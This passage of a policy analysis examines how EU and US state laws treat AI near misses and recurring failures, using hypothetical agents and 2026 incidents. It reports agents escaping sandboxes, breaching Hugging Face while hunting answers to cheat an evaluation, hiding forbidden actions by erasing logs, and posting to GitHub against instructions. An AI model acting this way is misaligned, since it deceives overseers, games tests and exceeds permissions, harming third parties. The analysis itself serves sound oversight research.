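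The Ladbroke Grove crash seriously weakens the claim that notification leads to action, because a duty to notify would have given the authority information it already had. It also undermines the simpler argument for reporting that repetition eventually makes a problem impossible to ignore. All eight earlier incidents had ended without disaster, so they could be read either as warnings or as evidence that the system was coping.

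The hindsight objection to Columbia also applies here. People remember SN109 because a crash followed. If a report led a railway to move some other signal in time, there was no crash or public inquiry, and few people outside the railway will have heard of it. We therefore can't judge from SN109 how often notification works, only that it is not sufficient.

Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley came closer to answering that question in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They studied a wide set of incidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2007, instead of starting from accidents. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. All these incidents were on record, so recording alone did not produce the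 improvement. This fits the experiments, in which people took more care when a near miss looked like a disaster that had almost happened.

The fall in identity-theft complaints under American data-breach laws suggests that a duty to notify may change behaviour before any authority responds. Such a duty could also work for AI, but a weakened safeguard is harder to recognise than a breach of personal data, and a developer that dislikes reporting might look less hard for failures.

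Changes after the Ladbroke Grove crash suggest that safety oversight had lacked independence. Maxwell, who joined Railtrack's safety and standards department shortly after the crash, recalls that the department became independent of the company. Turner describes the resulting system, in which one body sets standards, another investigates accidents and a third regulates. Investigators in such a system do not have to defend the decisions of the company that owns the signals.

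Engineers also made safety less dependent on drivers with the Train Protection Warning System, which applies the brakes if a train approaches a red signal too fast or passes it. Maxwell says its wider rollout substantially reduced risk, separately from the inquiry's recommendations. Part of the improvement therefore came from a new barrier that better reporting would not have replaced.

### Notification or better internal investigation

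A recurrence that could lead to serious harm is a good reason to recalculate the risk, but the developer can start doing that itself the same day. If the new estimate stays within the level of risk the developer had already accepted and nobody else depends on the failed part, an internal record is probably enough. A report to an authority would give its staff more to read and would rarely change anything.

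The evidence that people get used to hazards that recur without harm makes it harder to rely on the developer's own conclusion. The company could appoint an independent internal reviewer, but NASA had something close to this, and its headquarters safety office produced the 99% estimate. The reviewer would need the power to delay a release and access to the raw record, including events that nobody had labelled as anomalies. Even then, years of harmless repeats may affect the reviewer as much as the engineers. An authority is less affected by the release schedule and sees other companies, but it can also become used to a problem, as the inspectors did in the Ladbroke Grove case.

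The case for notifying an authority is stronger when an internal investigation, however good, could not protect everyone at risk. Suppose the hypothetical developer discovers that an update has switched off an access control it bought from a supplier, and that a forbidden command has already got past the monitor. Even a perfect internal investigation would fix only the developer's own product, leaving the supplier's other customers exposed. An authority could warn them or compel the supplier to do so. The same reasoning applies to a model whose developer cannot withdraw it from every company that runs it.

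To avoid another SN109, the authority must also be required to act on the report. It could set a deadline for the developer to explain what it has changed, name an official who can demand more, and check afterwards that the change worked. It could also require each report to list earlier events with the same apparent cause, as the American rule on drug trials does. An official who receives an eighth report with the previous seven attached must then decide whether the seven earlier responses were adequate, which is a separate question from whether the latest event did harm.

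## What European Union law requires

The EU AI Act makes an event reportable because of the harm it led to, whether or not the developer foresaw it. Under Article 3(49), a malfunction or other event involving an AI system is a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly" causes one of four kinds of harm. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* lists them: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" covers cases where someone acts on a wrong output, such as a doctor following a mistaken recommendation.

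Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are built into certain regulated products or intended for sensitive uses such as recruitment, border control and running critical infrastructure. Providers report to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices product safety) in the country where the incident occurred. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

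### No exemption for known risks

Suppose the invented agent deletes a hospital's medication records and this causes a patient to be badly hurt. A developer covered by either article must report the event, even if the system card described this exact failure and estimated its frequency correctly. If the same thing happens at another hospital, the developer must report that too. Neither article has an equivalent of the EU device regulation's exemption for documented and quantified side-effects.

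If the network filter stops the command, neither article requires a report, because the event has not led to any of the listed harms. This is true even if the filter was the last barrier and the behaviour was entirely new.

One exemption for known failures still applies under Article 73 of the AI Act. For AI systems that are medical devices or diagnostic tests, or safety components of them, the article requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, and the device and diagnostics regulations cover other harms. Suppose an AI system that reads tissue samples misses some cancers at the rate its manufacturer has documented. A missed cancer may lead to a death, but the diagnostics regulation exempts expected erroneous results from individual reporting, and the AI Act does not add a reporting duty.

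The entry on fundamental rights could instead turn apparent near misses into serious incidents. If the agent reads another customer's file and closes it again, nobody is visibly harmed. But if the file contains personal data, the access may have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be serious, but does not explicitly require the same of infringements. On a literal reading, even the agent's mildest escapes could be reportable every time, though an authority probably would not want a report about a single invoice read in error.

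Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also describes the Act as unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to a Commission spokesperson, it filed no formal report about agents that had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers claimed that those agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. If the agents tried and failed, the event was arguably a near miss that the Act did not require OpenAI to report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

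### Deadlines and what follows a report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets reporting deadlines for developers that sign its Safety and Security chapter. These deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems in *Article 73*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the law. Each period runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident or, under the code, of its model's involvement in it.

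| Result | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Models with systemic risk, Measure 9.3 of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

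The row on cybersecurity breaches is hard to reconcile with Article 3(49) of the Act, which does not mention breaches, and under the code the Act's definitions prevail. If a thief copies a model's weights and does nothing with them, the developer could argue that no listed harm has occurred. An authority could reply that the loss is itself serious harm to property. The code's drafters evidently expected developers to report such a theft.

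Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction matters for recurrences because a provider that recognises an old failure may want to reapply an old fix at once. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification, which partly guards against the kind of inaction that preceded the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

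Under the code, a developer can cover similar serious incidents in one report. If the agent causes serious injury at one hospital on 1 September and at another on 8 September, the developer may include both in the report due on 16 September. The second incident does not extend the deadline for the first. If the failure recurs the following spring, after the final report, the developer has to submit a new report.

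### Notice of a risk before harm

Article 20 of the Act gives providers of high-risk systems a separate duty that applies whether or not harm has occurred. A provider that learns that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority of the nature of the non-compliance and any corrective action.

Article 79 takes the meaning of "presenting a risk" from the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. A product presents a risk if it could harm protected interests "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" in its intended or foreseeable use. This definition nearly describes a known risk that is no longer under control.

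Suppose the provider sells the invented agent for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and a software update switches off the access control. The agent can now alter applications that it should not be able to open. If the danger has risen above an acceptable level, the provider must inform the authority, even though the agent has not yet altered any of these applications and the documentation already mentions its attempts to exceed its permissions.

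A reluctant provider could try to avoid this duty in several ways. It is the first to judge what is acceptable. If it restores the control within an hour, it could argue that the system no longer presents a risk by the time anyone understands what happened. It could also argue that a short outage does not count as non-compliance under Article 20. That last argument seems weak, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and a system is hard to call robust if an update can silently disable one of its controls.

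The authority can also learn of problems from companies that use high-risk systems. According to Gazeta Prawna, these companies must monitor the systems and pass on information about risks as well as serious incidents, so an employer that notices altered applications has a duty of its own. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system. The authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's requirements.

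Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have no express statutory duty to report a near miss, because Article 55 does not include one. The nearest substitute is the code of practice.

### The Model Report as a baseline

A developer that signs the chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report describes the model, its systemic risks and the mitigations, so later events can be compared with it. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also justify in detail why the developer considers the risks acceptable and state "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. The invented developer might write that its justification fails if any of the three barriers is out of service for more than a day.

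Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include the occurrence of a condition listed under Measure 7.2, changes in the model's capabilities or use, and "serious incidents and/or near misses involving the model or a similar model". The requirement applies whether or not the developer had foreseen the event. A near miss at a competitor can also count if the competitor's model is similar enough and the developer hears about it.

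The measure doesn't specify how much weight to give a single near miss. Under the code's broad definition, each of the 200 forbidden attempts the agent makes each week might be a near miss, and nobody could reassess a model that often. A better reading is that a near miss calls for an update only if it materially undermines the justification. Measure 1.3, which concerns the developer's general safety framework, supports this reading because it refers to near misses "likely to indicate" that risks are not acceptable. But Measure 7.6 lacks those words, and one could argue that the drafters left them out deliberately.

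The Model Report also covers only systemic risks. The code lists four that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. A near miss would probably not require an update if the agent almost showed a customer the wrong invoice, but it might if the agent repeatedly evaded its controls.

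### One near miss, step by step

Assume the hypothetical developer trained the agent's model itself, signed the chapter and described the agent's attempts at forbidden actions in its Model Report as a loss-of-control risk. On Monday 1 March, an update switches off the access control. On Wednesday 10 March, the agent issues a command to delete a hospital's medication records. The monitor misses the command, but the network filter blocks it. Engineers find the fault that evening and restore the access control.

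The developer has no serious incident to report, so it checks whether Measure 7.6 applies. If its Model Report listed an outage of more than a day as a condition under which the justification would no longer hold, the developer must update the report. If not, it may argue that all three barriers work again and the justification is as good as before.

With every barrier in place, the developer expected 0.0002 escapes a week, or about 0.01 a year. Without the access control, the rate was 0.02 a week, so the developer should have expected 0.02 × 9/7 ≈ 0.026 escapes during the nine-day outage. That is about as much risk as two and a half years of normal operation. The original estimate did not include the possibility that an update could disable a barrier unnoticed, and restoring the control does not correct that omission.

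If the developer accepts this, it must carry out a full risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still sound. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. Suppose management approves the new report on Friday 30 April. Measure 7.7 gives the developer five business days from approval to provide it to the AI Office, which would receive it by Friday 7 May, 58 days after the near miss. Most of those days pass before the approval, which starts the only fixed deadline.

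The updated report must include a changelog explaining how and why it has changed. The AI Office should therefore learn that a barrier failed, but the developer need not supply the chain of events or the root cause, both of which it must supply for a serious incident.

If the developer decides that its justification still holds, the AI Office may hear nothing. The code requires updates for a company's most capable models at least every six months, except when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it has access to, such as tools) have not changed since the last report. The exception does not mention mitigations, so an otherwise unchanged model with weaker mitigations could qualify.

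If the control fails again and a similar command gets through on 1 September, seriously injuring a patient, the initial report is due by 16 September. It must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, and the developer's response and recommendations. Under Measure 9.2, the developer must also supply a root cause analysis and any patterns reasonably connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses", but Measure 9.3 does not require either in the initial report.

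While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, adding this information as it becomes available. Once it has adopted corrective measures, it has 60 days to send a complete final report. If the developer resolves the incident quickly, it may never have to send an intermediate report, so it can leave the near-miss data for the final report.

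| What happens after 10 March | When the AI Office must learn of the near miss |
|---|---|
| The developer decides that its justification has failed and approves an update on 30 April | By 7 May |
| It decides that the justification holds, and no serious incident follows | Possibly never |
| It decides that the justification holds, and the September incident is still unresolved in October | By 14 October, if the data are available |
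| It decides that the justification holds, and it resolves the September incident on 20 September | By 19 November |

In the last two cases, the AI Office learns of the March event only after the harm, which the Office might have helped to prevent. The data would still help it judge whether the developer had ignored a warning.

If a near miss happens during internal testing, before the first release, there is no Model Report to update. The developer must take near misses into account when it identifies the model's risks, so the event should influence the report it submits on release. If the developer abandons the model, it never has to submit a Model Report.

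The Commission can also request information from developers. In late August 2026 it asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If it asked for every near miss of the past year, it could learn of the March event even if nobody outside the developer had heard of it. The code helps by requiring signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and produce them on request.

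### Who has signed, and which rules apply now

The code is voluntary. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Companies that signed the whole code accepted its Safety and Security chapter, while xAI signed only that chapter in 2025. Meta declined to sign the code. A developer that has not signed must still report serious incidents under Article 55 and find other ways to show that it assesses and reduces systemic risks, but that developer has not committed to updating a Model Report after a near miss.

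Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The rules for high-risk systems are further behind. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) appeared only on 26 September. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Commission's consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), still offered only the draft.

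The draft guidance describes reporting as an early-warning system that should help authorities identify potentially harmful patterns. This purpose favours reporting recurrences, because an authority that sees only the first event in a series cannot recognise a pattern. Near misses still fall outside Article 73, because guidance on the Act's definition cannot remove its requirement of harm. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Any of these becomes a serious incident only when it leads to a harm listed in the Act.

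The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, then postponed the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. In September 2026, Artificialintelligenceact.eu still showed 2 August 2026 as the start date of Article 73. But the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before the later dates, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify them are among those postponed. Article 20, which contains the Act's clearest duty to warn an authority before a known risk causes harm, was also postponed and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

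## What California, New York and Illinois require

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no American federal law clearly requires developers to report AI agents that break out of a test environment. The existing duties come mainly from three state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable event in essentially the same way. Like the EU AI Act, the three state laws mostly require a report only when an event has hurt somebody, but each also covers one kind of event that may have hurt nobody.

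### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four events.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authority | Death or bodily injury |
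| A catastrophic risk materialises | The harm that results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

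A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Illinois bill uses the same words. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

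The word "foreseeable" makes it hard to argue that a developer may stay silent about a risk it had foreseen. On a literal reading, a disaster that nobody could have foreseen would not count as a catastrophic risk. None of the four entries exempts known risks. If the invented agent deletes a hospital's medication records and a patient is hurt, and the event was a loss of control, the developer must report it even if the system card described the behaviour accurately. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that one forbidden command is a malfunction and that it never lost control of the model.

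A developer has nothing to report if the network filter blocks the command, or if a thief copies the model's weights and does nothing harmful with them. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting such a theft. California nearly required a report too, but late amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury to the entries on weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Another revision strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which was more than 100 deaths in the July 2025 draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

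A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, available from Counsel Stack, lists what the report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The list does not include the root cause or earlier occurrences, so an official could read a report of a fifth recurrence without knowing about the previous four.

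### Whether repeated deception increases the risk

The deception clause is the only part of the definition under which a developer might have to report a near miss. Suppose the hypothetical agent sometimes erases log entries to hide its forbidden attempts, and the system card already discloses both this behavior and that a monitor usually exposes it within a day. If the agent then does it again, has it demonstrated a "materially increased" risk?

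One reading of "increased" compares the risk with the developer's earlier assessment. A repeat that matches the card would then not count as an increase, because the developer had already allowed for it. This reading is natural, and it would save the authority from receiving a report every time the agent erased a log entry.

Under the other reading, the baseline is the risk there would be if the model did not deceive its developer, so a repeat can qualify even if the card predicted it. The statute's text gives this reading some support. It excludes deception in certain evaluations, which suggests lawmakers considered exceptions and did not make one for known behaviour. The statute's findings also state that timely reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a known risk can be ongoing.

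Even on the narrower reading, a repeat may have to be reported if it shows that the monitor is worse than the developer thought. Suppose the developer gives a 5% probability that its monitor has a blind spot. A sound monitor would miss 1 concealment in 100, and the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 1 in a million. A monitor with a blind spot would miss half of them, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The estimate behind the system card is therefore

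0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 5 in 100,000.

Each time the monitor misses a concealment that is later found by other means, the odds that the monitor has a blind spot increase by a factor of 50 (0.5 ÷ 0.01) under Bayes's rule.

| Concealments missed | Probability of a blind spot | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Change from the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5 in 100,000 | |
| One | 72% | 72 in 100,000 | Fourteen times higher |
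| Two | 99.2% | 99 in 100,000 | 37% higher |
| Three | 99.98% | 100 in 100,000 | Less than 1% higher |

A developer that compared each event with its latest risk estimate would report the first miss, but could argue that the third barely increased the risk, even though the monitor would still have its blind spot and the developer would now be nearly certain of it. Comparing all three events with the estimate behind the published card avoids this, because the third leaves the risk about twenty times higher than the card implied. Under a similar rule, drug companies keep reporting an unexpected reaction until they have amended the source document.

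When the monitor catches a concealment, that is mild evidence that the monitor is sound, so the narrower reading would not require reporting the concealment.

The statute also leaves open whether "materially" refers to the relative or the absolute change. In this example, the risk increases fourteenfold but is still small, at about 7 in 10,000 a year. But few people would accept that chance of a catastrophe from one product without wanting to hear about it.

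### The broader definitions that lawmakers dropped

Two earlier bills would have covered more events that had not yet done harm. One was SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. The California legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The other was the first version of New York's RAISE Act. The state's legislature passed it in 2025, then replaced its definition with California's before the law took effect, as Sidhu and colleagues describe.

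| | SB 1047 | First version of the RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Covered | Covered | Not covered by itself |
| A model acting on its own, without a user's request | Covered | Covered | Covered only if it meets one of the four entries |
| Theft or escape of a model's weights | Covered | Covered | Covered only with death or bodily injury |
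| Evidence of increased risk | The event must demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | The event must provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Required only for deception, which must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Both bills set a high threshold for "critical harm". The RAISE Act defined it as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 referred to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. So an access control that stopped an agent from opening the wrong invoice could have failed completely without triggering a report. If the same control kept an agent away from a power grid's switches, its failure could have been reportable under either bill, even if the developer had long known that the agent tried to reach them.

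The bills also differed on whether the event itself had to increase the risk. SB 1047 required that it did, as when an update switches off a barrier, while under the RAISE Act the event only had to be evidence that the risk was higher. The RAISE Act's wording suits recurrences better, because a forbidden command that gets past two barriers doesn't make the agent more dangerous, but it may show that the developer had underestimated the danger.

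A rule about failed controls would probably have produced more reports, and developers would have disagreed about which failures were "critical". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. But lawmakers could have made that change and still kept failed controls in the definition, because requiring developers to report failures is a form of transparency.

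### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition but gave developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* repeats all four categories in California's definition, including the requirements of death or bodily injury.

In Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also warn law enforcement or a public safety authority within 24 hours.

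The date from which the reporting deadline runs matters most for deception, because a developer may need weeks to decide whether a deceptive act demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose engineers have good reason on 10 March to believe that an agent's concealment shows such a risk, and they confirm it on 24 March. In Illinois, the report is due by 13 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 24 March and has until 8 April.

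Fischer and Presta say both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says large developers in Illinois must carry out the core duties, including incident reporting, from 1 January 2028. The Illinois law may therefore take effect a year before developers have to report anything under it.

### What happens to a report

California accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This partly addresses the concern that only the developer can see its own logs, because a hospital whose records have disappeared can file a report even if the developer considers the event too familiar to report.

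Other developers are unlikely to learn much from these reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report, but Mayer Brown (2025) notes that its contents must be anonymised and aggregated. Confidentiality may encourage candour and keep details from attackers. But a developer that uses the same faulty access control as a competitor could wait a year for a summary that does not identify the fault.

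Developers must also report on some risks when nothing has gone wrong. In California, they send the Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Large developers in Illinois submit confidential risk assessments every three months unless they agree on another schedule with the agency. A summary could show that a known risk had worsened, but it would cover only catastrophic risks.

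### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment breached Hugging Face. California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The definition suggests this was because the breach caused no death, bodily injury or catastrophe, even though the agents had arguably escaped OpenAI's control.

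The deception clause is harder to rule out. By OpenAI's account in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the AI was looking for secret information that would let it cheat in the evaluation. Cheating in a developer's test could count as deceiving the developer. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because it covers only those designed to elicit deception. An official would still have to decide whether the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls and whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arguably the incident did demonstrate such a risk, since the statute lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude more cautiously that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting standard.

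Wiener said Newsom was mistaken to choose a narrower law over the original bill, SB 1047. That bill covered failed controls and models acting on their own, so it might well have required a report. OpenAI could have argued that stealing the answers to a test did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties. The first RAISE Act would have made that argument harder to make, because the breach could have been evidence of a danger that already existed.

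Unlike the EU rules for banks and certain digital companies, SB 53 has no provision for adding up smaller events. If agents break out ten times because of the same weakness and injure nobody, the developer can assess each breakout separately and report none of them.

### Proposals to widen reporting

In August 2026 OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" means the definition would cover near misses, and it doesn't require the conduct to be new. But monitoring produces an internal record, and the state would learn of the conduct only if the law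 also required companies to report it.

Newsom's executive order N-9-26 of 18 September asked state agencies how California could extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order set a 16 November deadline for recommendations and imposed no new duties on developers.

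Anthropic and OpenAI both sent the governor proposals in October. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* reports that they disagreed about how to stop a dangerous model but agreed on wider incident reporting. Both proposals would cover cases in which a model gets around safeguards or exceeds its permissions. Anthropic also proposed that developers publish risk reports at least every six months, which would give officials a more recent baseline for judging a recurrence.

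Such a rule would need a further threshold. If all of the invented agent's forbidden attempts counted, the developer would file more than 10,000 reports a year. Counting only attempts that passed at least one barrier would reduce this to about 100 a year, as long as the access control worked.

The California Government Operations Agency published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November. They would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators can propose bills once they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting".

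As the press and the governor's office describe them, none of these proposals distinguishes new risks from known ones. A 48-hour deadline would make that distinction hard to apply anyway, because engineers would seldom know the cause that soon. A developer could report the event first and identify it as a recurrence in a later update.

The agency also wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Under the present definition, the state could stop a model over a risk that its developer had no duty to report. The shutdown power would therefore need wider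 reporting to work well.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which the research organisation GovAI published on the day of Newsom's order, goes further on near misses. It recommends that governments require developers to report them, including those that occur in training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure and that authorities check that the fixes have been made. Those checks would be especially useful for recurrences, because an authority that had confirmed a fix would have reason to ask why the failure had returned.

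According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to do so. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules on reporting critical safety incidents if they are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Those rules need not require a report to California, so if the state recognised them, it might depend on federal officials to pass on news of a recurrence.

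### How much reporting is worthwhile

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a critical first step. They see its main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit themselves to stricter rules, and they want California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. By that standard the present definition performs badly. If the breakouts of 2026 fall below the threshold, the law collects little evidence about the very failures that have alarmed lawmakers. (One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, which also supports wider reporting.)

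Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more wary of regulation and warns that even the existing reporting duties could become an administrative formality. That concern is fair for a broad rule, because a developer that had to describe hundreds of blocked commands might send the same paragraph each time, and officials might stop reading. It is a less persuasive defence of the current definition, which did not require the Hugging Face breach to be reported.

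Reason also criticises the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, noting that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that pace, developers could match a 2 × 10²⁶-operation model four years later with only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. A failure that a frontier developer had reported to California could then recur in an equally capable model whose developer had no duty to report it. The legislature anticipated part of this problem when it acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

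## How AI developers handled the agent incidents of 2026

The laws in force in 2026 rarely required a report unless serious harm had occurred, so developers largely decided for themselves how to treat that year's agent incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI staff had seen earlier versions of the same behaviour weeks before its worst instances.

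### What company policies said about repeats

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the published policies of leading developers in November 2025. It found no Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. In its policy, since rewritten, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 safety standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

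Both commitments depend on a model's capabilities, so the fact that a safeguard failed twice would not by itself have triggered either one. Google's wording at least makes the adequacy of mitigation part of the test and applies equally to old and new risks, but Google only "aims" to share the information.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed, through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement could cover a safeguard failure at one company, though the Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear.

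OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. Under the framework, staff assess the severity of a potential incident, investigate its root cause, scope and impact, and then check whether any law requires a report. The framework doesn't distinguish new risks from known ones and has no rule for recurrences. OpenAI also considers whether to contact anyone voluntarily, but it commits to reporting only events that the law already covers.

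The framework lists loss of control as a risk, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's controls. Like the EU code, it requires OpenAI to justify accepting a risk. OpenAI also promises to rate models from one to three for each type of risk. A published rating with reasons would be a useful baseline document.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no loss-of-control ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this broke California's law, while OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Either way, outsiders had no published rating to compare with the summer's incidents. The framework also covers internal models only "in some cases", and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

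### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and then published its result.

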